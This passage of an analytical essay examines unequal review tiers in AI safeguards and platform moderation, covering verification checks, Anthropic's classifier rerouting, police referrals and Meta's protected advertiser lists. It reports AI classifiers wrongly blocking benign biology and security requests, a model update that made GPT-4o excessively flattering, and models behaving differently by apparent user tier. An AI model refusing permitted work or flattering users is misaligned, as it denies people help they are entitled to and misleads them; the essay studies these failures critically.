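OpenAI gives rejected individuals fewer options. They can try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override or explain a decision. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company reported passing the identity check but still being refused. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. A teammate got through OpenAI's check after trying several devices, which suggests a technical fault more than a judgement about risk. In another post,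 *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, who works for a Saudi scheme that pays people to report flaws, said that checks of his national identity card and passport kept failing.

These posts can't show how often verification goes wrong, since people OpenAI approved without trouble had little reason to post. But OpenAI has acknowledged one larger mistake, a technical problem in its process, and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. Although the error was OpenAI's, these users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

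Neither company publishes approval or refusal rates by firm size or country. The closest figure is OpenAI's statement in April that it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Outsiders could also learn a lot from the share of individual applicants who fail and the share of those who later pass with the same documents. If the second share were high, it would mean that the check was often wrong.

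### Rerouting to another model

*Rerouting* means passing a flagged request to a different model, or to a stricter mode, instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with Fable. When a small AI classifier detects a request about dangerous biology or hacking, a less capable model answers it. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Opus 5 by August. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the system notifies users of the switch.

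A wrongful reroute does less harm than a wrongful refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a good model. Anthropic was willing to make many wrongful reroutes. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

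Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". It classifies cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. Penetration testing is high-risk dual use, a category that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block until Anthropic had better ways to limit it to people it trusts. The classifiers also blocked a large fraction of low-risk dual use requests and some benign ones. SC Media quoted an IBM security researcher who said that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post.

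Estimates of how often Fable 5 fell back at launch vary enormously:

- Anthropic put it at under 5% of sessions.
- Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, recorded about 8% of the tasks in its general index, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports.
- Vals AI, another tester, found that nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions triggered a refusal.
- A small test by seconds0 used 120 harmless academic questions, of which the classifier blocked 43, or 36%. It blocked every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, and none in mathematics or philosophy.

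These figures can all be right because the blocks were concentrated in a few subjects. If 3% of sessions concern biology and all of them fall back, the overall rate is 3%, but a biology teacher who has paid for Fable can never use it for work. An average over all sessions is a poor measure of wrongful blocks for the same reason Meta's platform-wide average was.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly helping people with everyday health and study questions. That figure counts every fallback, whether or not it was warranted, so it isn't a false positive rate. Professional researchers in fields like toxicology and molecular design were still sent to Opus 5. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists, who now face the same kind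 of entry check as security professionals.

People also have unequal chances of getting a mistake corrected. The message OpenAI showed unverified users in May suggested rephrasing the request or joining Trusted Access. Approved Daybreak customers can report an unexpected block to OpenAI's support staff, with the request ID and a short description of the task. In practice, users must enter a higher tier before a person will review a block, and those who fail verification can only rephrase.

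### Distress and age

OpenAI also reroutes conversations to protect users. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), ChatGPT had been sending the parts of a conversation that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which take longer to answer. In October 2025, the company began sending those parts to GPT-5 Instant for people who had chosen a faster model, so that they would get a quicker answer. Mental health experts advised on the changes. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the router failed to detect distress or switched models for someone who was not in distress, such as a person writing a sad short story.

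A second system predicts whether a user is under 18. Users it classifies as minors get a version of ChatGPT with less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play, among other limits. When the prediction is uncertain or there is too little information, the system treats the user as a minor. Adults can then prove their age to unlock the other features.

This default reduces errors about children but increases errors about adults. In a hypothetical product with a million users, 100,000 are minors. The system recognises 90% of them and mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would restrict 90,000 minors and miss the other 10,000. It would also restrict 45,000 adults, who would make up a third of all restricted users. A lower threshold for classifying someone as a minor would catch more of the 10,000 but restrict more adults.

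Adults who are wrongly restricted can fix the mistake by giving up some privacy. This is a small burden for most people but a large one for someone who uses ChatGPT because they don't want to be identified, or who has no valid document. A minor whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain, so OpenAI will hear much more about adults mistaken for minors than about minors mistaken for adults.

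For teenagers, a flag can also lead to human review. If the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may alert a parent and may share what parents or emergency services need to keep the teenager safe. Parents receive these alerts through linked accounts, which the teenager has to agree to. A teenager who is afraid of their parents may well refuse, so the alerts probably miss some of those at greatest risk, though for some of them an alert to a parent would itself be dangerous.

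### Reports to the police and the Tumbler Ridge case

Escalation outside the company is rarer and more serious. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its software detects a user who seems to be planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

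Two months earlier, OpenAI had flagged the account of a user from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that, over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it, because it judged the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt people. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, most of them at the town's secondary school.

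OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Later in February, it told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company reported them. It said it would have reported this account under the newer criteria. It had also discovered that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

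More human review would not have prevented this mistake. The software flagged the right account, and several of the people who reviewed it were worried, but the case did not meet the threshold for telling the police. The ban did little, since the user could open another account. It is impossible to know whether a report would have stopped the attack, because the police would have received it about eight months beforehand, with no date or target.

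Lowering the threshold for reporting users also harms people. Suppose a company's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers report 100 accounts, including two of the ten, while under a looser rule they report 2,000, including seven of the ten. The looser rule identifies five more attackers and adds 1,895 reports about people who would not have attacked anyone. These numbers are invented, but attackers are so rare that most reports will be wrongful under any workable threshold.

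The two errors harm different people. When a company misses a threat, the victims are people who may never have used its product and had no say in its rules. A wrongful report harms the user, who may be a novelist, or someone with intrusive thoughts who told a chatbot because they were ashamed to tell a doctor. Some users will only have a short conversation with an officer, but the result could be far worse for others, especially people with a mental illness or in places where the police are quick to use force. Wrongful reports also leave police less time for other cases.

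I expect pressure after a disaster to push companies to report more, because missed attacks get far more publicity than wrongful reports.

OpenAI learned about its mistake in Tumbler Ridge from the news. It will not learn that a report to the police was unnecessary unless they tell it, and even they may not know whether a visit prevented harm or frightened someone who posed no threat.

The tier also affects which conversations can reach this stage. OpenAI's reviewers can judge a consumer's threat because they can read it. If someone writes the same words through a business customer with zero data retention, OpenAI's staff may see only a category and a severity, and the customer decides whether to call the police.

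## What unequal review does to incentives

The error rates in the earlier sections are based on the assumption that people behave the same way no matter how closely they are checked, but users, reviewers and companies all have reasons to adapt.

### Whether breaking the rules pays

In the simplest model of deterrence, a violation pays if

gain > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Protective review lowers the chance of a penalty, but not necessarily by much. In the earlier worked example, the platform removed 81% of violations on listed accounts and 89% on ordinary ones. If each removal cost the account's owner $100, a listed user would come out ahead on average only if a violation were worth more than $81 to them, and an ordinary user only if it were worth more than $89. The difference would therefore affect only decisions about violations worth between $81 and $89, and there would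 be few of those.

The gap can be much larger if the platform is also slower to close listed accounts. Suppose it closes an account after k removals, and the owner then loses L. If the platform removes each violation with probability p, an owner who breaks the rules until the account closes loses an average of p·L/k per violation.

In late 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents with two very different values of k, in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud. According to other documents, some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. If losing an account costs $2,000 and p is the same as in the worked example, the average penalty per violation is about $223 for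 the small advertiser and $3.24 for the large one. A scam ad that earns $50 would then be profitable only for the large advertiser.

These figures come from different documents. Strikes per ad would also be a fairer comparison, because large advertisers run more ads and eight strikes in 20 ads is far worse than 500 in a million. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective and distorted view, that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. He did not address the strike counts in his published replies. EU regulators have since reached a preliminary view that Meta's handling of scam ads breaks European law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Meta can still respond before a final decision.

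A large advertiser may also have more to lose. In the example, it would face the same average penalty as the small one if losing its account cost it $137,500, which is plausible for a real brand. But Beijing Tengze, one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers, had no evident reputation to protect. Meta found that more than half of its ads broke the rules against deceptive practices, and at first responded by charging it more. Reuters looked for the company's headquarters and found that the registered address didn't exist. Meta said it later cut ties with the company.

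Charging suspected fraudsters more is itself a deterrent. Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95% certain of fraud, and makes less certain suspects pay more to win ad auctions. This penalty starts immediately instead of after hundreds of strikes. Stone said scam reports fell in tests and revenue dropped slightly. But if the software is right that each advertiser in a group has a 60% chance of being fraudulent, about 40% of that group are innocent and pay the surcharge anyway.

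### When protection is for sale

Extra review also raises the gain from a violation if the post stays up in the meantime. Meta keeps running flagged ads bought through its main Chinese agencies until a person checks them, which can take days or never happen. One internal document described the delay as "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

Some agencies market this protection, and one promised clients an 80% lower chance of suspension. A Reuters reporter told three resellers that he wanted to run banned ads, and all three accepted him for a slightly higher commission. Each account cost $30 or less to set up. His ads, which asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, reached more than 20,000 users. The ads may have passed Meta's automated checks without any protection, so the test is stronger evidence that protected accounts are for sale than that the protection works.

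Such a market changes who is in each tier as well as how they behave. Even if protection never tempted an honest advertiser to cheat, fraudsters would have the most reason to buy it. In May 2025 Meta's staff sampled 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and found that protected accounts accounted for over 75% of that spending. But Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through these agencies, so protected accounts may have had a similar share of spending on lawful ads.

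Changes in enforcement over time are more informative. In the second half of 2024, a special Meta team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta says the team was always temporary. Some of the fall probably came from removing fraudsters rather than deterring them, but the rebound suggests that fraudsters responded quickly to weaker enforcement.

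Evidence from American healthcare separates these two effects better. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied audits of claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Each dollar spent on the audits saved the government $24–29, mostly by deterring unnecessary care rather than by recovering past payments. Shi found no evidence that the reduction in care harmed patients' health. This supports the deterrence model for investigative review, at least of organisations that can study the rules and adjust.

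### Avoiding lawful requests

The same model predicts *chilling effects*, in which people avoid lawful activity because they fear the consequences. In the worked example, the chance of a wrongful removal was 1.84% for an ordinary account and 0.4% for a listed one. If each removal cost the user $100, the expected cost of publishing a lawful post would be $1.84 from the ordinary account and $0.40 from the listed one. A post worth $1 to its author would be worth publishing only from the listed account.

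Most of the evidence on chilling effects concerns surveillance rather than wrongful flags. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 827 Swiss internet users. Over six weeks, participants read 19 news articles on sensitive topics, each randomly assigned in a version that mentioned data surveillance or one that didn't. In one pair, the control article covered a new abortion ban in an American state, while the other described women deleting period-tracking apps after such bans because they feared how others might use the data.

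After reading about surveillance, the same person felt 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion on a five-point scale. The odds of being comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13%, and the odds of being comfortable disclosing something personal fell by 23%. These effects are small, but the articles raised people's sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of five, so a suspended account might have a much larger effect. Women, older people and the less educated were less comfortable overall, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that reminders of surveillance affected them more.

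Festic and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of real behaviour. Visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles and Google searches for sensitive terms both fell after the 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. The evidence on moderation is weaker. After a German law against online hate speech took effect, researchers found slightly more deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship. In an American experiment, notices about surveillance and about content moderation both produced negative feelings, but only the surveillance notice had a chilling effect. Consumers might therefore hold back more because an AI company's staff can read their chats than because its filters are strict.

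But a high share of people in the survey by Tran and colleagues discuss health with chatbots, which suggests that worry about privacy doesn't stop most users. The survey can't show which questions they decided not to ask.

Checks can also deter people by being a nuisance. Many American insurers require *prior authorisation*, meaning that a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect using the random assignment of patients to Medicare drug plans. Requiring authorisation cut a drug's use by 26.9%. Half of the patients affected took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The figure combines refusals with requests that doctors never made, so it doesn't isolate a chilling effect. But it shows that a check can change far more behaviour than the number of formal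 refusals would suggest.

### What reviewers stand to lose

A reviewer has personal reasons to treat powerful users differently. Suppose that wrongly penalising someone costs the reviewer A, in complaints and awkward meetings, while wrongly clearing them costs B. A reviewer who thinks only of these costs will penalise a post if the chance that it breaks the rules is greater than

A / (A + B).

If a complaint and a missed violation are equally bad for the reviewer, the threshold is 50%. If a complaint from a famous user is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The reviewer would then clear more wrongful flags but also more correct ones, which raises both c and m in the earlier formulas. Some users will complain even about a penalty they deserve. If such a complaint would be worse for the reviewer than a missed violation, the reviewer is always better off clearing the post.

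The incentive was plain at Meta, whose lists took account of which executive might have to deal with a complaint. After the sample of 800 accounts, one employee asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies that controlled the protected ones. According to Reuters, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million, and even then wanted to check that colleagues in charge of ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

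In a document from early 2025, the team vetting advertisers was also told not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed that year had together brought in $67 million a month. Removing an average one for six months could have used up about three quarters of the allowance, if nobody else had bought the advertising space. A team under such a limit has good reason to pursue small fraudsters first. Stone said that 0.15% was a projection and not a hard limit, and the removal of those four campaigns somewhat supports his account.

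These employees decided on whole accounts, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about moderators who judge single posts. Moderators whose managers expect a certain number of decisions an hour may instead be tempted to choose whichever answer takes less work. In an ordinary queue, that is probably to agree with the classifier. In Meta's list review, it could be to clear the post, because clearing it ended the process. The same target could therefore make reviewers too harsh on ordinary users and too lenient on listed ones.

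Knowing an account's tier could influence even a reviewer who has nothing to fear, because the reviewer might assume that a listed account earned its place by following the rules. That assumption would be reasonable if joining required a good record, but Meta's lists could include persistent rule-breakers.

Making reviewers identifiable might give ordinary users some of the same leverage. In 2026 the Texas Department of Insurance proposed requiring insurers' notices of refused treatment to include the name or registration number of the doctor who made the decision. Identifiable reviewers might take more care, but they might also become more lenient towards doctors who complain a lot.

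### Whether companies still repair the common service

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a failing service can get worse when its most demanding customers leave, because they are the most likely to complain effectively and managers face less pressure without them. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks, and thought the trucks had drawn away the customers who would have made the most trouble.

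Separate review paths could have a similar effect without anyone leaving the product. A newspaper whose posts always get a second review has little reason to campaign for better review of everyone else's. Anthropic changed its data rules after large customers objected, but most of what it offered them was useless to consumers.

Meta's handling of scams fits the argument. In 2022, it told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because such scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. In 2023, its staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

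Meta also gave regulators special attention. It feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser, and knew that Japanese officials were searching its public ad library for scams. Reuters reports that staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Soon the searches turned up almost none. Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the tactic to its global playbook. Stone pointed out that these deletions removed the ads from the whole platform, so users benefited too. But staff were choosing which ads to review based on what officials would see, and those may not be the ads that do the most harm.

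Fixing review for one group can make things worse for others. When Taiwan required verification, Meta complied, but the ads it blocked there ran more often in other countries. Meta acknowledged in a company document that both the revenue and the harm would move to other countries.

Other evidence supports the opposite view, that improvements made for important customers later reach everyone. Large customers can pay for the development of a feature, which may then be cheap to extend to others. In 2020 Google announced that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta began verifying political advertisers in 2018, and a former director expected it to verify the rest. It had not by 2025, although Stone said that 70% of its revenue came from advertisers it considered verified. Meta had estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about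 $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

Cost may explain which improvements spread from large customers to consumers. Once an AI company has built a better classifier or a way to encrypt prompts, it can offer it to another million users fairly cheaply, but a guaranteed human review costs nearly as much for the millionth user as for the first. Consumers can therefore expect to get large customers' software sooner than their access to reviewers. Meta's use of several reviewers on ordinary users' cases is a partial exception, and it came after years of pressure from the Oversight Board.

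The effect of leaving business data out of training is harder to predict. It may help consumers with common problems and hurt those with specialist ones. The company would still see plenty of homework and health questions that its AI handled badly in consumers' chats. But if most requests about drug chemistry or network security come from businesses, wrongful refusals in those fields could persist for a self-employed chemist too. Anthropic's biology update, which mostly helped with everyday questions, is consistent with this hypothesis, but the company also had safety reasons to keep blocking specialist requests. A better test would compare how quickly wrongful refusals fall in subjects where most requests come from businesses and in subjects where most come from consumers.

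### Tiers earned by a record

Some American insurers and states let doctors earn lighter review through "gold card" rules, which exempt doctors from prior authorisation if the insurer nearly always approves their requests. In principle, this gives everyone still under ordinary review a reason to follow the rules, whereas lighter review based on fame or revenue rewards people for being famous or spending money.

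Very few doctors have qualified for exemptions from prior authorization. A 2021 Texas law offered them to doctors with a 90% approval rate for a particular service over six months. MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief* reports that 3% of the state's providers met the standard. In Vermont, Cigna's *Report to the House Committee on Health Care* (2023) said none of the participants in its pilot qualified. UnitedHealthcare requires a 92% approval rate over at least two years, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

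Failing to qualify doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor made bad requests. In 2025, the Texas Legislature extended the period from six months to a year after complaints that it was too short. Insurers' mistakes can also spoil a doctor's record. AcademyHealth (2026) reports that 80.7% of appealed denials are reversed. Doctors presumably appeal their best cases, so the error rate for all denials is probably lower, but a wrongful denial that nobody appeals could still count against the doctor. The new Texas law lets doctors challenge a refused exemption, and the proposed rules would let an independent reviewer examine a random sample of 5 to 20 of the denials that led to it.

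Small samples make the test unreliable. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas' *2026 Prior Authorization Exemption Renewal Results Now Available* (2026) explains that the insurer rechecks exempt doctors by drawing at least five claims at random and requiring 90% of them to be medically necessary. With five claims, all five must pass. The table shows a doctor's chance of passing, if each claim is independently necessary with the probability given:

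| Share of the doctor's claims that are necessary | Chance of passing with 5 claims | Chance of passing with 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 96% |
| 80% | 33% | 5% |

With only five claims, a good doctor could easily lose the exemption and a mediocre one has a fair chance of keeping it. Large practices may have an advantage regardless of their number of claims, because they can employ staff who know how to get requests approved. Ravi Gupta, a researcher quoted by MDedge, raised this concern and also warned that exempt doctors might become "more indiscriminate".

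There is some evidence that doctors order more when they are exempt from an insurer's checks. Blue Cross VT (2024) told Vermont legislators that exempt doctors in its pilot ordered more scans and other advanced imaging than they had before, and more than doctors outside the pilot. Orders rose for 65% of the doctors in one tier and 49% of those in the other, and individual changes ranged from a 90% fall to a 600% rise. The insurer was raising concerns about a bill that would limit its checks, and it didn't show that the additional scans were unnecessary. The 49% figure is also what one would expect if the exemption had no effect on that tier.

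Insurers disagree about the overall result. *Effective Gold Carding Programs are Based on Evidence and Value for Patients* (2022), a survey of 26 insurers by the trade group AHIP, found that 69% of those with gold card programmes had seen some benefits, such as less paperwork, and 73% had seen some harms, such as higher costs. Brot and colleagues estimate that abolishing authorisation for all Medicare drugs would add $96 of drug spending per patient each year and save $10 of paperwork. Gold cards should cost less than that, because they exempt only doctors whose requests insurers would mostly have approved anyway.

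None of these figures gives the share of exempt doctors' treatments that were unnecessary, so the effect on errors is unknown. Sun, Alpert and Jeon, in *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, are studying a policy that combines exemptions with regular audits. This should deter abuse better than a permanent exemption if insurers can act on what they find. Texas insurers have to wait. In an example from the Texas Department of Insurance, an insurer can't withdraw an exemption before January 2027 if it is based on records up to June 2025. Arkansas has further weakened the link between exemptions and performance. MultiState reports that in 2025 the state barred insurers from withdrawing a gold card on the grounds that a doctor's use of the exempt procedures had risen by 25%, and extended the exemption to the doctor's whole practice.

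An AI company could use records in a similar way, for instance by guaranteeing human review to any account whose earlier flags were nearly all mistaken. The freelance security tester who can't meet Anthropic's requirements for organisations might qualify after a year of legitimate work. But the company would first have to review enough of the freelancer's flags to establish a record, and an attacker could buy an account with a good record, much as fraudsters rent protected accounts on Meta.

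## Whether one specification survives unequal review

A company that says it holds everyone to the same rules could mean at least four things:

- *The same text.* One specification covers every user.
- *The same behaviour.* The model or classifier treats the same request in the same way, whoever sends it.
- *The same error rates.* Once all reviews are over, every tier has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.
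- *The same chance of correction.* Someone whom the system wrongly flags is as likely as anyone else to get the mistake reversed, and as quickly.

The platform in the earlier worked example meets the first two standards, because it has one content policy and its classifier treats both kinds of account alike. It fails the other two. After review, the false positive rate is 0.4% for listed accounts and 1.84% for ordinary ones, and reviewers clear 80% of all wrongful flags on listed accounts but 8% of those on ordinary accounts.

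How well the specification predicts the platform's treatment of users depends on whether a post has been wrongly flagged. Before publishing a rule-following post, users in any tier can be at least 98% sure that it will stay up. After a wrongful flag, the specification is still a reasonable guide for listed users but a very bad one for ordinary users, who lose 92% of their wrongly flagged posts.

Equal error rates don't guarantee an equal chance of correction. Reviewing only the group that a classifier wrongly flags more often can equalize two groups' false positive rates, but then nobody in the other group would get a mistake reversed. The lack of review matters most when the mistakes aren't random. If a filter blocks harmless questions at random, the user can ask again. Asking again would not have helped a biology teacher when Fable 5 first came out, because its classifier blocked almost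 every biology question.

### What the specifications promise

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave." The document ranks instructions by their source. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, and no one can override root rules in any conversation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new version with the old and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weak defaults that context can override.

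Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the order of authority in the Model Spec: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The same order is meant to apply to everyone, but two people who send the same words through different apps can still get different answers without any breach of the specification. For example, a homework app for children might refuse a question about drug doses that a hospital's app answers.

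It also calls for treating one group of users differently. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on top of the safety rules that apply to everyone. For example, the model should encourage these users to involve a trusted adult when there is a credible risk.

*Claude’s constitution* "is written for our mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic also has "some models built for specialized uses that don’t fully fit this constitution." That wording alone doesn't settle whether the constitution covers a model like Mythos, which only approved customers can use. Businesses that build products on the covered models can adjust Claude's default behaviour within limits set by Anthropic. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

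Both companies leave room for rules beyond their published documents. Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines, which "should never conflict with the constitution as a whole." In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the public Model Spec "may not include every detail" but was fully consistent with the behaviour it intended. Readers can't check this because they haven't seen any details that were left out.

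These promises concern the first two meanings of uniformity, the text and the model's behaviour. The second is more an aim than a guarantee. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still admits its production models fall short of the text, and says only use can show how well they follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, against OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI has since built a set of tests meant to measure how well models follow the specification (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

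An average score on such tests could hide differences between tiers, because people on different plans don't always use the same model. On the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the change applied to Free and Go users and people who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit. This may have been a sensible way to fix a problem that mainly affected the free model, but it shows why a company should test adherence on each plan. Researchers have also found that models can behave differently depending on the user's apparent tier, so giving every tier the same model may not ensure equal treatment.

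### Published conditions and unpublished differences

A single rule can treat people differently. "Verified defenders may receive working exploits" applies to everyone, in that anyone who meets the condition gets the benefit. OpenAI's *Changelog* presents Daybreak this way, as a programme for "approved defenders" to use in explicitly authorised work. Someone the model refuses can find out that the tiers exist, apply for one, and argue that they qualify. A researcher can send the same request from an account in each tier and compare the results.

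A silent downgrade can do more harm than an open refusal, because users who don't know that they are getting a weaker answer have no reason to check it, complain or try another product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after a backlash over silently downgrading some requests to Fable 5. It continued to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to create competing AI systems and partly for national security reasons. Anthropic said the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". That may well be true, and a company is entitled to such a rule.

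Meta's lists gave some users a benefit that could easily have been a public rule. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, users with cross-check protection once had 24 hours to edit or delete a rule-breaking post to avoid a penalty. Plenty of ordinary users would have deleted a post if warned, and Meta could have offered the same period to anyone with a good record. The Oversight Board notes that some Meta employees considered the company's exemptions for favoured users "not publicly defensible". A company's willingness to publish a condition is a fairly good test of whether the condition is fair.

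Publication doesn't solve everything. A company could announce that "some accounts may receive additional review", which would be accurate but tell users almost nothing. A clear condition can still have a high error rate, as when an identity check turns away a real security researcher. Some details should also stay secret, because an attacker who knew exactly what triggers a classifier could stay just below the threshold. But a company can keep the threshold secret while publishing who is eligible for a tier, what the tier changes, and how to challenge a decision.

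OpenAI has accepted part of this obligation. In its October 2025 Model Spec, it promised further openness when it adapted a model's behaviour in significant ways, and said that customisation in its own consumer products should not override anything above guideline level. These commitments were among the document's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the 2026 version. The commitments cover the model's behaviour, so OpenAI could keep them and still give some users much better human review than others.

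### The case against tiers

The best-known argument against tiers comes from the Oversight Board. It called Meta's claim to apply the same policies to everyone "misleading" because few posts reach a reviewer who can apply all of those policies. Most reviewers can't make allowances for newsworthy posts or for posts that break the letter of a rule but not its spirit, and they can't apply any rule that Meta thinks needs additional context.

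This is a more serious complaint than that Meta enforces its rules inaccurately. Courts make mistakes, and may make more when a defendant has a bad lawyer, but they can still apply the same law to everybody. If only some defendants were allowed to plead self-defence, the others would in effect live under a different law. The teacher in the opening example had no realistic way to use the medical exception, so for her the rule was a ban on nudity without that exception.

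The argument is weaker when a machine can apply every exception itself. A chatbot doesn't need a senior colleague's permission to recognise that a question about poisons comes from a worried parent. But AI companies also use separate classifiers that can block or reroute a request before their best model answers it. The user then loses the benefit of any judgement that model should exercise under the specification, and may need a person to restore it.

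The Board also objected on grounds of dignity, one of Meta's stated values, which includes the expectation that Meta will treat all users fairly. It added that Meta would not need special lists to respect human rights if it moderated everyone's posts more accurately. This is right in principle, but no platform is close to being that accurate. At 99% accuracy, Meta's 100 million daily enforcement attempts would still have produced a million mistakes a day.

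Tiers can also take away other people's chance to have mistakes corrected. As of May and June 2022, users could not appeal around a third of the content in cross-check to the Board. Someone harassed by a protected user might wait longer for Meta's decision and then have no outside body to appeal to. The second and fourth standards usually concern the person whose post or request the system is judging, but victims of violations also need a way to get mistakes corrected.

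Even so, the Board did not demand equal review. It thought posts should get "different rights-oriented prioritization" while moderation remained so imperfect. In May 2021, it had asked Meta to publish the relative error rates of cross-check and ordinary enforcement, which would have shown whether the rules were uniform in the third sense.

### The case for tiers

A company that gives the simplest defence, that human review is scarce, still needs a reason for its choice of whom to review. If it can't review every case, it has to leave some people out, and nobody is at fault for that. But scarcity doesn't explain why those people should be the ones without fame or money. Avoiding mistakes doesn't explain it in the worked example either, because sharing the reviews equally produced just as many.

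Confidentiality can be such a reason. Banks, hospitals and law firms have a duty to protect their clients' secrets, and Anthropic says these institutions' staff are already trained and cleared to read the material.

The tiers don't closely match the duty of confidentiality. A solo lawyer owes her clients the same secrecy as a thousand-lawyer firm does, but an ordinary subscription doesn't give her the same control. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's June retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable class of models, and that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses. Professional duty and commercial value are both reasons to favor large customers, so it is hard to tell which one shaped the policy. The argument from confidentiality would be much more convincing if Anthropic offered similar privacy to individual lawyers and doctors who proved their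 profession.

Confidentiality is a good reason to stop outsiders from reading a conversation, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the customer alone decide what happens after a safeguard flags something. Some customers want to decide this themselves, and one praised Anthropic's new safeguards for giving it "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected." The customer could keep its conversations private and still have to report the totals suggested earlier.

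Anthropic also says that none of its optional enterprise controls "change model behavior". If so, banks and consumers who use the same model meet the second standard of uniformity. This is valuable because a large customer can't buy itself a more permissive Claude through these controls. But the controls do change what happens after the software raises a flag, which determines how often a wrongful flag leads to a penalty and who can cancel one.

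### Whether error rates should be equal

The harder argument for tiers is that some mistakes matter more than others, so equal error rates may be the wrong goal. A platform can always equalise its error rates by making its service worse. In the worked example, cutting reviews for listed accounts from 6,400 to 640 would give both groups a false positive rate of 1.84%, but it would raise total wrongful removals from 2,128 to 3,496. Fewer violations would stay online, but rule-following posts from ordinary accounts would be wrongly removed as often as before.

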